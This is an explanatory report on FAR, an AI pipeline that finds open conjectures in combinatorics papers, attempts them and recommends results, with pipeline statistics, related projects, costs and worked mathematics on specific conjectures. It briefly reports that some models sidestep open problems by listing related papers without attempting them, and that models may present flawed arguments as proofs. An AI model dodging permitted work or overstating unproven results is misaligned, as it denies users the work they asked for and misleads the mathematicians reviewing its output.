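# FAR, an AI system that finds open conjectures in mathematical papers and tries to settle them

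## What is FAR, and what problem was it built to solve?

FAR, short for Find, Attempt, and Recommend, is an AI system that searches mathematical papers for unanswered questions, tries to answer each one, and recommends the results it judges worth a mathematician's time. Users name a research area, and the system chooses the problems. In a pilot in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite objects, FAR went through thousands of papers and recommended 77 results for human reading.

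### Authors and dates

Zeyu Zheng, Shengtong Zhang, Jeremy Avigad, Prasad Tetali and Sean Welleck described FAR in *The Problem Is the Problem: Towards Scalable Mathematical Discovery*, dated 17 August 2026. On 2 September, the French site Techno-Science published an article about the pilot, *Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles pour trouver et résoudre des problèmes* (Adrien, 2026). The article covers the August paper, not a new version of FAR or a second trial.

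Four of the five authors work at Carnegie Mellon University. Zheng's *Research Statement* lists results in extremal combinatorics, which asks how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable, and work on BFS-Prover-V2, an open-source AI theorem prover. Tetali heads the mathematics department and works on discrete mathematics and probability, according to the university's *Prasad Tetali* page. Avigad directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) noted in April. Welleck studies how neural networks can learn structured reasoning, according to Johndrow's *From Proof to Program*. The fifth author, Zhang, is a doctoral student at Stanford, and *Shengtong Zhang's Website* lists several combinatorics papers, including one in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Three of the five specialize in the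 pilot's field or close to it, which mattered because the authors did the first human reading of FAR's results themselves.

### The vocabulary of open problems

Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem* introduces combinatorics with the card game Set. A typical question in the field is how many of the game's 81 cards can be on the table with no valid set among them. The answer is 20. Many other questions in combinatorics concern graphs. A graph is a collection of points with lines between some of them, and a tree is a graph that is in one piece and has no closed loops.

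An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer. For example, suppose someone wants to keep as many of the whole numbers from 1 to N as possible, but no kept number's reciprocal may equal the sum of two other kept numbers' reciprocals. They can't keep 2, 3 and 6 together, since 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/6. What share of the numbers can they keep as N grows? *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, this share was known to approach a fixed limit above 5/8 and below about 0.861, but nobody had determined the limit's value.

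A conjecture is a claim that mathematicians believe is true but have not yet proved. For example, the graceful tree conjecture is that the points of any tree with n points can be numbered from 1 to n so that no two lines have the same difference between the numbers they connect. For a chain of four points, the numbering 1, 4, 2, 3 works because the differences are 3, 2 and 1. In October 2026, the same paper presented an AI-proposed argument for every tree with at most seven end points, where earlier work had reached four. The conjecture remained open for trees in general.

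A proof is a chain of deductions that covers every case. For example, we can prove that at any party, the number of guests who shake hands an odd number of times is even. Each handshake adds two to the sum of the guests' handshake counts, one for each person, so the sum is even. If an odd number of guests had odd counts, the sum would be odd. Checking examples, however many, doesn't prove a claim about infinitely many cases. Researchers had confirmed the Jamison caterpillar conjecture, a claim about the shape of trees whose subtrees are largest on average, for all trees with up to 24 points, but larger trees remained unchecked.

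A conjecture can be resolved by a proof, which has to cover every case, or by a disproof, which needs only one counterexample. The mathematician Paul Erdős believed that a regular grid was essentially the best way to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved this. Hulick explains in *How AI solved an open math problem* that the model found a more complicated arrangement in which the number of such pairs grows faster.

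A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. If asked about the party guests, it would write a paragraph much like the one above. But Welleck told Johndrow that nobody can tell from the output alone whether the mathematics is right.

An AI agent is a language model given a particular job. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another system that attempts open problems, defines an agent as a call to a model with instructions for its role and the research material it needs. One agent might look for a numbering that works for some family of trees while another checks the argument for gaps. Other developers use the word more broadly, to include models that can also search the web or run programs.

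Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. To put the handshake argument into Lean, a user would have to define the guests and their handshakes exactly and justify each step, including those a human reader would accept without explanation. Lean can already check recent research in combinatorics. The Erdős–Sós conjecture was that if the points of a graph meet more than k − 1 lines on average, the graph contains every tree with k lines. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it in 2026. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026) extends that proof to a more general statement and points to a Lean version of the extension.

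### Model reasoning and expert attention

Zheng and colleagues start from the premise that reasoning by language models is a limited resource and expert review is even more limited. A mathematician chooses the problem and reads the answer, while the model does only the work in between. Adrien describes the human role similarly, adding that checking a proposed proof can take longer than finding an interesting question.

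Two recent experiments give a rough idea of what model reasoning costs. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reported an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. At 300 dollars per problem, the whole run would have cost about 106,000 dollars, or nearly 12,000 for each problem resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models a budget of 300 dollars per problem on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four resolved none.

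These sums are only a rough guide for FAR. Both experiments required proofs in Lean, which adds work, and Bloom picked the 68 problems partly for their difficulty. A question from the end of a recent paper may have had far less attention than an Erdős problem, and may be much easier to settle. If most attempts fail and the chance of success varies greatly between problems, then what FAR can settle on a given budget depends largely on which problems it tries.

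More money buys more computing, but expert attention is harder to expand. A specialist takes years to train, and only a handful of people may be able to judge a proof of a narrow conjecture quickly. A group of specialists in algebraic combinatorics faced this shortage in 2026. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that they had assembled open problems that they expected publicly available models to be unable to solve, and that OpenAI, using internal models, proposed solutions to 21 of them. The specialists consider 10 of these solutions genuine. They had also received a proposed bijection, a rule that pairs off two collections to show that they have the same size, but had not yet assessed it.

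The work of assessing outputs grows with the number of attempts. Zámečník and colleagues ran their system on about 3,800 problems and selected 485 outputs for human assessment. They acknowledge that their expertise does not cover all the fields involved, and they say the remaining bottleneck is judging correctness, scope and novelty. All three have to be judged because the argument may contain an error, the output may settle a weaker statement than the one in the source paper, or someone may have already published the result.

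One way around the shortage is to work only on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 mostly unsolved problems, each with a checking program. The research group Epoch AI also takes this approach, and its project description on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, describes the evaluation of ordinary papers as labor-intensive and "error-prone even for humans". This approach limits the range of questions, because a program can confirm that a particular numbering of a particular tree works but cannot confirm, by running through examples, that every tree has such a numbering. FAR takes its problems from the research literature as mathematicians wrote them, so it cannot count on a ready-made checker for each. Its developers instead tried to reduce the human work through the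 way the system selects what people read.

### From a chosen problem to a research direction

In most of the well-known cases, a person chose the problem before a model saw it. According to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing a website that lists 1,179 of Erdős's conjectures when one of them, number 339, looked too simple to still be open. Sawhney then took it to ChatGPT. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem, and the model solved it, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Larger studies can also depend on human judgment. Bloom chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* by hand from 652 that were open.

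FAR takes a research direction as input. The user specifies an area of mathematics, and the system searches the literature for open problems in it, so nobody has to choose them individually. Thousands of failed attempts are acceptable if a few others produce interesting results, whereas a user who gives a model a single problem is left with nothing if the attempt fails. The drawback is that the user has less control, since the results will be on problems the model was able to solve, which may be far from the questions the user cares about most.

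The change also helps fill a gap in the evidence about AI and mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so readers know how many problems were solved but not how many were attempted. A system that collects its own problems and attempts every one it keeps can provide both numbers.

In exchange, FAR has to do work that a curated list has already done. Problems on the Erdős website, which someone maintains, have clean statements and a recorded status. A conjecture in a research paper may depend on definitions given ten pages earlier, and it may have been settled since the paper appeared. The paper on trees and butterflies was in its final proofreading when news came that GPT-6 Astra had proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in full. After some adaptation, the proof also established a conjecture that the paper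 itself had posed. A program that read only an earlier draft would have listed both as open. A problem can also be copied inaccurately, and Zámečník and colleagues point out that a correct proof of the inaccurate statement may not help with the original problem. FAR therefore needs a status check, which keeps only the candidate problems that appear well posed and still open, before it tries to solve them.

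Combinatorics is a natural place to try this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review that used a language model to classify papers, found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI, and combinatorics had by far the most. Conjectures in combinatorics also tend to have short statements. A reader can understand the graceful tree conjecture in a minute or two, while a typical conjecture in algebraic geometry takes months of preparation.

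### The comparison with search engines and recommender systems

FAR's design is based on an analogy with search engines and recommender systems. A search engine takes a few words from a user and ranks far more pages than anyone could read. A recommender system picks a few items, such as films or products, from a large catalogue for a person with limited time. Both commonly filter everything with methods that need little computation, then run more demanding calculations only on the items that remain.

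In this comparison, the open problems scattered through the literature are the catalogue and the research direction is the query. The Erdős website is like the hand-made directories of the early web, reliable but no larger than its editors can manage. The names of FAR's first and last stages fit the comparison, since Find is the search and Recommend produces the short list that a mathematician sees. The middle stage has no counterpart in film recommendation, where the films already exist. FAR has to produce the proof or counterexample it recommends, and that result may be wrong.

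This makes a bad recommendation more harmful. A poor film takes up an evening, but a flawed proof can occupy a specialist for days, and a few of those would discourage anyone from opening the next one. FAR's triage, the automated selection among resolutions that other AI agents have already accepted, therefore has good reason to be strict. Strict triage can also do harm that is harder to see, because a correct and useful proof that it leaves out may never reach a reader who could recognize it.

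## How does FAR get from thousands of papers to 77 results?

In the combinatorics pilot, FAR picked out the papers in the field, extracted candidate problems, checked which were still open and attempted those. Other AI agents reviewed the answers, and a final triage left 77, which went to the authors. Adrien gives the count after every step, and the last column of this table is calculated from those counts.

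| Step | Input | Output | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting papers | 51,110 papers | 5,245 papers in combinatorics | 10% |
| Extracting problems | 5,245 papers | 6,453 candidate problems | 1.2 per paper |
| Status check | 6,453 candidate problems | 4,717 problems | 73% |
| Attempt | 4,717 problems | 1,050 answers presented as new | 22% |
| AI review | 1,050 answers | 598 accepted resolutions | 57% |
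| Triage | 598 resolutions | 77 recommended results | 13% |

Overall, 1.6% of the attempted problems led to a result that FAR passed on, or about one in 61.

Adrien explains what each step is for but not how FAR carries it out, and includes none of the instructions the developers gave the models. Other projects have documented similar work in detail. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 14,056 research problems for training language models. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenConjecture, a weekly updated collection of conjectures from recent papers. FAR may work differently, but these projects show what the steps involve and where they tend to fail.

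Suppose, for example, that a paper on communication networks contains this sentence on page 14: "Conjecture 5.2. Every sparse network with at least four points has at least two pairs of points of equal degree." The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet there. On page 3, the author defined a sparse network as a graph that is in one piece and has no triangle, meaning no three points that are all joined to each other by lines.

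### Selecting the papers

FAR first keeps only the papers in the user's research area. Adrien doesn't say where the 51,110 papers came from or how FAR recognized combinatorics. It kept 10.3% of them, close to what a general collection of mathematics papers would give. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* covers 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before publication. Combinatorics was the main subject of 3,382 of them, also 10.3%. The match could be a coincidence.

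If FAR wrongly drops a paper in the first selection, it loses every problem in that paper, and later steps cannot recover them. Wrongly keeping a paper only adds some reading and perhaps a few off-topic problems. This is a reason to make the first selection generous.

Shortening long papers can also lose information. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* surveyed papers for statements about AI use. It converted each paper to plain text and kept only the first and last 150,000 characters of the 1,007 longest. This does little harm in a search for statements about AI use, but in a search for conjectures, the missing middle might contain a definition that a conjecture depends on.

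The invented paper might be labelled computer science because it is about communication networks. A filter based on subject labels would then drop it, but one based on abstracts might not. In this example, FAR keeps it.

### Extracting candidate problems

The second step produced 6,453 candidate problems, which Adrien describes as conjectures or potentially open problems. That is an average of 1.2 per paper, but the number probably varies widely between papers. In a June 2026 snapshot of OpenConjecture, 1,675 papers had at least one conjecture that a model had labeled as open. Of these, 1,049 had exactly one and nine had eleven or more.

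Mathematicians often state a conjecture under its own heading, so the simplest way to find conjectures is to look for those headings. OpenConjecture collects the statements under them. This approach misses questions that authors leave in ordinary prose, such as a remark that nobody knows whether a bound is the best possible.

FAR's first AI agent, the Extractor, handles one document at a time. It looks for the full text and discards any document behind a paywall. It then maps the document's sections, definitions, main results and likely locations of open problems. Using the map, the agent goes through every section and collects both explicit questions, with markers such as "Problem" or "Is it true that", and implicit ones. To avoid missing any at this stage, it keeps even problems marked as solved in the document. It records a quotation and a page number for each problem.

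The Extractor then rewrites each candidate so that a reader can understand it without the document. It is instructed not to guess, so if the document doesn't supply a necessary definition, it sets the candidate aside for review. Finally, it merges near-duplicates and runs a set of checks that catch, for example, problems that still refer to "the graph above" or contain claims the document doesn't support.

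This procedure found an average of 16.9 questions per document across 1,233 documents, and 358 in one of them. The documents were mainly lists of open problems, records of workshop sessions and papers about open problems, which helps explain why they yielded far more than the papers in FAR's pilot.

Son and colleagues noticed that some of the extracted problems still lacked definitions or assumptions after the first rewrite, so they added a second agent, the Refiner, which rereads the document and adds what is missing. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether 500 problems were self-contained before and after this step, and the share rated self-contained rose from 67.2% to 94.2%. The average length grew from 290 characters to 1,192.

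One of these problems is about strings of letters. The first version was that every *p*-free word is part of a maximal *p*-free word, with neither term defined. In the refined version, *p* is a pattern, and a *p*-free word contains no instance of it. A *p*-free word is maximal if adding any letter at either end would create an instance. For example, suppose the only letters are a and b, and the pattern is any block of letters that appears twice in a row. Then aba is maximal, because adding a letter at either end gives aaba, baba, abaa or abab, each of which contains such a block.

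The same problem often appears in several documents. Son and colleagues used a program that measures text similarity to find near-duplicates among all 20,835 refined problems, and removing them left the final 14,056. Adrien doesn't say whether FAR removes duplicates. If it doesn't, a popular conjecture could appear several times among the 6,453.

Four doctoral students in mathematics submitted 138 reviews of the finished problems, and 115 gave the top rating on all five measures of clarity. The students judged only whether a specialist could understand each problem without its source, so a clear problem that misstated its source could still have received top ratings.

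Jenne and colleagues had more trouble with missing context. They used the model GPT-5.6 Luna to collect the definitions and assumptions behind each conjecture. An AI reviewer often judged the collected context incomplete, even after the team revised the instructions and tried stronger models. Authors may state an assumption only in the introduction, or omit it because everyone in their subfield knows it.

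When a program extracts the invented conjecture, it has to include both conditions in the definition of "sparse network", that the graph has no triangles and that it is in one piece. If the program copies only the sentence on page 14, "sparse network" is undefined. If it replaces "sparse network" with "graph", the conjecture becomes false. A triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner has degrees 3, 2, 2 and 1, so there is only one pair of equal degree. If the program keeps the ban on triangles but omits the requirement that the graph be in one piece, the conjecture is also false, because a chain of three points plus a separate fourth point has degrees 1, 2, 1 and 0, which again gives only one equal pair.

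Something similar seems to have happened with real conjectures. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, models refuted some combinatorics conjectures with very simple graphs, such as a closed loop of five points. One model offered a single point with no lines as a "literal counterexample". The researchers suspect that the mathematicians who posed some of these conjectures meant to exclude such cases.

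### Checking whether a problem is still open

The status check removed 1,736 of the 6,453 candidate problems. The source paper is a natural place to start such a check, since the author may state a conjecture in the introduction and prove it later, or mention it only as background.

For OpenConjecture, a small model, GPT-5 Mini, reads each conjecture with the 20 lines before and after it. The model labels the conjecture open, not open or uncertain. In the June snapshot, it labeled 3,030 of 3,738 conjectures open, 689 not open and 19 uncertain. But a proof later in the paper may fall outside those lines, and they can't include work that other mathematicians have published since.

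Jenne and colleagues therefore ran a second check with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 2,261 of the conjectures that had passed the first. It rejected 337, or 15%, but some conjectures that had already been settled still passed. When they had models attempt 200 of the remaining conjectures, some responses pointed to a proof in a revised version of the source paper or in a later paper by someone else. Nine of the proofs that passed AI review were for conjectures that a later paper had already settled.

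A more thorough check is to search later papers for an answer. The Refiner searches up to ten that cite or extend the source. Zámečník and colleagues also had agents search the literature for each problem after checking whether the source paper resolved it. These searches take longer and can still miss an answer that uses different terms.

Small differences in wording can also change whether a problem is still open. One of the doctoral students who reviewed problems for Son and colleagues replaced a strict condition on the curvature of a space with a slightly weaker one. The student explained that whether anyone had already settled the question depended on which version the author meant.

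Suppose the invented paper proves Conjecture 5.2 for trees in a theorem just after it. The general conjecture is still open, so the status check should keep it. But suppose another paper, by someone else, describes every graph that has only one pair of points of equal degree. A reader could use this description to settle the conjecture in a minute. That paper might never use the phrase "sparse network" or cite the invented paper, so a search could easily miss it. In this example, the search misses it, and FAR attempts the problem.

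### Attempting the problems

FAR attempted each of the 4,717 remaining problems and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. Adrien doesn't say what happened in the other 3,667 cases. Some attempts may have ended without an answer, and others may have found one already in the literature.

Jenne and colleagues published the instructions for their own attempts. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a conjecture and the full paper, and told it not to assume the conjecture was true. The model had to return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved", and cite any outside result it used. According to the instructions, a claimed proof with a gap is "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED".

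If the first attempt failed, the researchers gave both the conjecture and the failed attempt to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with new instructions to treat the earlier work as untrusted notes and not to conclude that the problem was unsolvable just because it was open. Any conjecture that remained unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro with both earlier attempts. Seven of the 11 proofs from this last round built on the earlier work.

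Instructions like these can greatly affect how many real attempts a system makes. Some models respond to an open problem by listing related papers and stating that nobody knows the answer. Son and colleagues read 100 responses from openly available models, and 21 did this. They then wrote instructions requiring a serious attempt and tested them on 500 problems with one of the models. The share of responses that avoided the problem fell from 22% to zero.

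Jenne and colleagues allowed web search in the first round, where the model made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. Some responses seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem, so the researchers turned off web search for the later rounds. Without it, the model is less likely to discover that someone has already published the answer.

A model with the full definition could prove the invented conjecture as follows. Take a sparse network with n points, where n is at least 4. The network is in one piece, so each point has a degree between 1 and n − 1. There are only n − 1 possible degrees for n points, so at least one pair of points must have the same degree. Suppose there is only one such pair. Then every degree from 1 to n − 1 must occur. Some point A has degree n − 1, so it has a line to every other point. Another point B has degree n − 2, which is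 at least 2, so B has a line to A and a line to some third point C. But A also has a line to C, so A, B and C form a triangle, which a sparse network can't contain. So there must be at least two pairs.

### AI review and triage

Other AI agents reviewed the 1,050 answers and accepted 598. Adrien doesn't say how many agents read each answer or whether they had access to the source paper.

Reviewers need the source paper to check whether the problem was extracted accurately. In the invented example, suppose the extraction had left out the ban on triangles and the model had answered with the triangle and its extra point. The answer would correctly disprove the extracted statement, but not the paper's conjecture. A reviewer with the source paper could find the definition on page 3 and reject the answer.

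To review an answer, Jenne and colleagues gave it and the full paper to a new instance of the model that had written it. Zámečník and colleagues reviewed some of their results with a system that treats the extracted problem only as a hint. The source paper has to support the problem under its intended reading, and the proof has to be substantially correct. If the reviewing model finds that either condition fails, or can't decide, it rejects the result.

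Triage reduced the 598 accepted resolutions to 77. According to Adrien, these seemed interesting enough to deserve mathematicians' attention, but the article doesn't give the criteria. Jenne and colleagues have tried one possible approach, having a model sort counterexamples by originality. The lowest category is for examples that any specialist would try first, and the highest is for constructions that can't be reduced to known ingredients. The model put about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from each of the first two rounds in the lowest category. If FAR's answers were similar, a strict triage could justifiably have left many of them out.

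A system could also rank problems before attempting them, which would save money if the ranking were accurate. For OpenConjecture, models score each conjecture on how likely someone is to solve it soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures the models went on to prove and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. A system that attempted only high-scoring problems would miss many it could solve.

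The proof of the invented conjecture should pass AI review, since it is correct and addresses the statement the author intended. But it is only a few lines long and uses little more than counting, so triage would probably leave it out. It would then join the 521 resolutions that passed AI review but that FAR did not recommend.

### Models and costs

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists the AI tools named in the FAR paper as gpt-oss-120b, gemini-3.5-flash, gemini-3.1-pro, gpt-5.5 and "opencode agent". Gpt-oss-120b is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The two Gemini models are from Google, and Flash is faster and cheaper than Pro. GPT-5.5 is also from OpenAI, which has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Opencode is an open-source program that lets a language model read files and run commands.

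The list doesn't show which model did which step. A language model compiled it from the paper's text, and the survey covered every disclosed use of AI, so some of these tools may have had a role outside FAR.

Using both cheap and expensive models makes sense for a system like FAR because the number of items falls so sharply. An extra dollar per item would add $51,110 to the first step but only $598 to triage. The amount of text also falls. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found that a mathematics paper averages about 106,000 characters. At that length, FAR's starting collection would contain about 5.4 billion characters, and the 5,245 combinatorics papers about a tenth of that.

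The first steps also require less mathematical skill. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* used GPT-5.6 Terra at a low reasoning setting to find statements about AI use in 32,944 papers, since the task did not require mathematical reasoning. Recognizing that a paper is about graphs is similar. Extracting a problem accurately is harder, so Son and colleagues used GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. A cheaper model may save a few cents at this stage, but if it omits a definition, a much more expensive attempt to solve the problem may be wasted.

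Solving the problems requires stronger models. Son and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to attempt the problems in their collection. Two AI judges each assessed a sample of 1,000 attempts and rated only about 4% as correct.

Neither Adrien nor *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* gives a cost for FAR's pilot, but the three rounds that Jenne and colleagues ran give some idea of what an attempt can cost. The median cost per conjecture was $0.97 in the first round (all 200 conjectures), $0.41 in the second (118) and $1.71 in the third (92), so the total was very roughly $400. The first round cost more per conjecture than the second even though the model wrote less, apparently because it had to read the full paper and the results of its searches.

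A low price per attempt makes it much easier to afford a system that attempts every problem it keeps. 4,717 attempts would cost about 4,600 dollars at 0.97 dollars each, compared with about 1.4 million dollars at 300 dollars each, the budget in the *FrontierMath Erdős* experiment.

### Why none of the percentages is a success rate

FAR's success rate would be the number of open problems it correctly settled for the first time, divided by the number it attempted. The pilot's counts don't include either number.

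The 73% pass rate on the status check depends partly on how FAR treats doubtful cases. Son and colleagues labeled 59% of their problems as open, 18% as unknown, 15% as partially solved and 8% as solved. A check that kept only the open problems would pass 59%. Keeping the unknown ones too would raise the pass rate to 77%, and adding the partially solved ones would raise it to 92%, without changing how many problems were really open.

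The 22% counts all answers, correct or not. A model that more readily presented flawed arguments as proofs would raise it, and a better model might too. Jenne and colleagues used newer models and up to three rounds to obtain a proposed proof or counterexample for 125 of their 200 conjectures, but they warn against treating that result as a rate of solved problems.

They give the same warning about the share of answers that pass AI review. This was 57% in FAR's pilot, and it would be higher with more lenient reviewers and lower with stricter ones. Reviewers can also accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one.

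The 13% that passed triage reflects how selective the developers wanted FAR to be. If FAR had recommended 150 of the same 598 resolutions, the figure would have been 25%. The overall figure of 1.6% also depends on this selectivity, because it leaves out correct resolutions that were judged less interesting in triage. The invented conjecture, for example, would count among the 98.4% of attempts that led to no recommendation, even though its proof is correct.

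FAR's pilot has a denominator of 4,717 problems, unlike the announced AI solutions that Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". But the count is approximate, because some of the problems may be duplicates or inaccurate copies, and others may not have been open. If FAR's status check let through the same share of non-open problems that Jenne and colleagues caught with their second check (15%), about 700 of the 4,717 would not have been open.

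The numerator, the number of correct and new results, is much less certain. According to Adrien, the authors examined 15 of the results and found all of them correct, though one was already known. At least 14 attempts, or 0.3%, seem to have produced a correct and new result. The upper limit is about 22%, which would require all of the other 1,035 answers to be correct and new. To narrow this range, specialists would have to read a sample of those 1,035, including some that the AI reviewers rejected.

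## Which conjectures did FAR settle?

Zheng and colleagues highlight four results in their abstract. One answers a question of Erdős and Straus about binomial coefficients. The other three concern problems posed by Davies, Jenssen, Perkins and Roberts, by Ikenmeyer, Pak and Panova, and by Lund, Saraf and Wolf.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists the first as proved. Its table of individual problems stops at 1989, so it would not include the other three, which come from more recent work. The names alone are not enough to tell which statements FAR settled in those three cases, or whether it proved or disproved them. Davies and colleagues, for example, stated four conjectures in a single paper. Their published work narrows the possibilities and shows that some candidates would be far harder to settle than others. One of the four conjectures FAR settled may be the result that, according to Adrien,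 someone had already obtained a few months earlier.

### Erdős and Straus on binomial coefficients

The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. For example, C(5, 2) = 10 because there are ten ways to choose two people from five. Divisibility questions are about when one binomial coefficient is a multiple of another. For instance, C(11, 5) = 462 is a multiple of C(6, 5) = 6, but C(9, 4) = 126 is not a multiple of C(5, 4) = 5.

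*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* describes FAR's problem only as a question on "divisibility among binomial coefficients" and dates it to 1977. Many questions fit that description. The following one may not be the one FAR answered, but it shows what such a question involves.

The question is whether every whole number n has some k for which the product of the k consecutive whole numbers starting at n divides the product of the next k. For n = 2, the smallest k that works is 5, because 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720 divides 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 × 11 = 55,440 exactly 77 times. Smaller values of k fail. With k = 2, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 does not divide 4 × 5 = 20.

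Dividing both products by 1 × 2 × … × k turns this into a question about binomial coefficients. The first product becomes C(n + k − 1, k) and the second becomes C(n + 2k − 1, k). In the example, 720 becomes 6 and 55,440 becomes 462.

For n = 3, the smallest block that works has four numbers. For n = 4, it has 207, and the first product alone has almost 400 digits. A nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer lets us test divisibility without multiplying these numbers out. It states that the number of times a prime p divides C(a + b, a) equals the number of carries when adding a and b in base p. To test k = 4 for n = 2, for example, we check whether 5 divides C(9, 4). In base 5, the sum 4 + 5 is 4 + 10 = 14, with no carry, so 5 does not divide C(9, 4). To test k = 5, we need one factor of 2 and one factor of 3 in C(11, 5). Adding 5 and 6 produces one carry in base 2 and one in base 3, so C(11,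 5) has both factors.

The same method works for n = 4. The smaller coefficient is C(210, 207) = 2⁴ × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 19, so adding 207 and 210 must produce at least four carries in base 2 and at least one in each of the bases 5, 7, 11, 13 and 19. The addition produces six carries in base 2 and at least one in each of the other bases.

A general proof is difficult because k must have the right digits in many bases at once, and a change that produces a carry in one base may remove one in another. A disproof would need a starting number for which every k fails, and a finite search alone cannot show this.

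Erdős and Straus asked a question, so the label "proved" presumably means that the answer was yes. The same table lists as disproved a question of Erdős and Graham about large sets of numbers in which a + b never divides 2ab. A language model assigned these labels from the authors' own descriptions, without checking the mathematics.

This is one of the older problems in the survey. Of the 329 problem records with a date, 68 are dated before 1990. Of the 50 earliest problems that authors reported as fully resolved, 14 are connected with Erdős.

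### Davies, Jenssen, Perkins and Roberts on independent sets

An independent set in a graph is a set of points with no lines between them. If the points are guests at a party and the lines connect guests who know each other, an independent set is a group of mutual strangers and a triangle is three guests who all know each other.

*On the average size of independent sets in triangle-free graphs* (Davies, Jenssen and colleagues, 2016) compares the size of the largest independent set in a graph with the average size. A closed loop of five points has 11 independent sets: the empty set, five single points and five pairs. Their average size is 15/11, or about 1.36. The largest have two points, so the ratio of largest to average size is about 1.47.

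In some graphs, the ratio is almost 1. For example, if there is a line between every two of n points, the largest independent set has one point and the average size of an independent set is n/(n + 1). Davies and colleagues conjectured that this can't happen in triangle-free graphs and gave several versions of the claim.

| Conjecture | Graphs | Largest size divided by average size |
|---|---|---|
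| 1 | All triangle-free graphs | At least 4/3 |
| 2 | Triangle-free graphs in which every point has at least d lines | At least 2, minus an amount that shrinks to zero as d grows |
| 3 | All triangle-free graphs, with a suitable weighting of the average by set size | As close to 2 as desired, or above it |
| 4 | Graphs without r points that all have lines between them | At least 1 + 1/r, and the same bound as in Conjecture 2 when every point has at least d lines |

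They chose 4/3 partly because a triangle has exactly that ratio. The lowest ratio they had found in a triangle-free graph was about 1.433.

These conjectures matter because they bear on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3, k) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains either a triangle or an independent set of k points. For example, any six people include three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, but five people can include neither, so R(3, 3) = 6. James Shearer showed in 1983 that, for large k, R(3, k) is at most about k²/log k, where log is the natural logarithm.

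Davies and colleagues gave another proof of Shearer's bound. They showed that in a triangle-free graph of n points, each with at most d lines, the average independent set has at least about n × (log d)/d points. Suppose a triangle-free graph of n points has no independent set of k points. The neighbors of any point form an independent set, since a line between two of them would complete a triangle, so every point has fewer than k neighbors. The average independent set then has at least about n × (log k)/k points. It also has fewer than k points, so n is at most about k²/log k.

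That argument uses only the average. If the largest set were always at least 4/3 times the average, the same calculation would reduce the bound by a quarter. Conjectures 2 and 3 would each cut the bound in half.

The proof of the bound on the average is short enough to sketch. Pick an independent set at random, with every set equally likely. Call a point free if none of its neighbors is in the set. A free point is in the set with probability 1/2, because adding or removing it always leaves an independent set. Let z be the average number of free neighbors per point. There are two ways to estimate the share of points in the random set:

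- If a point has j free neighbors, it is free itself only when all of them are outside the set. Since the graph has no triangles, these neighbors have no lines between them, and the probability is 1/2 multiplied by itself j times. Averaging over all points puts at least (1/2) × 2^(−z) of them in the set.
- A point has on average z/2 neighbors in the set, and each point in the set is a neighbor of at most d others. This puts at least z/(2d) of all points in the set.

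The first estimate falls as z grows and the second rises, so the worst case is where they meet. For d = 8, they meet at z = 2, where both equal 1/8. The average independent set in such a graph therefore contains at least an eighth of the points. For large d, Davies and colleagues got a better bound by making smaller sets more likely to be chosen, even though this lowers the average they were trying to bound from below.

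In *Triangle-free graphs with the fewest independent sets*, Buys, van den Heuvel and Kang (2025) strengthened a companion result on the number of independent sets to depend on the average number of lines per point instead of the maximum. But the gap between the largest and the average size of these sets proved harder. In January 2026, *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* restated Conjecture 2 and noted that any fixed improvement over a ratio of 1 would be "a very significant breakthrough".

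If FAR had proved any of the first three conjectures, it would have improved Shearer's bound. That would be a remarkable result for a pilot study, so FAR seems more likely to have found a disproof or settled a narrower statement, though this is only a guess.

One of the statements in Conjecture 4 has a simple disproof. It uses ten pairs of points, with a line joining the two points in each pair, and ten single points, each joined to every paired point. No four points are all joined to each other, because any four include two single points or points from two different pairs, which are not joined. Every point has at least 11 lines.

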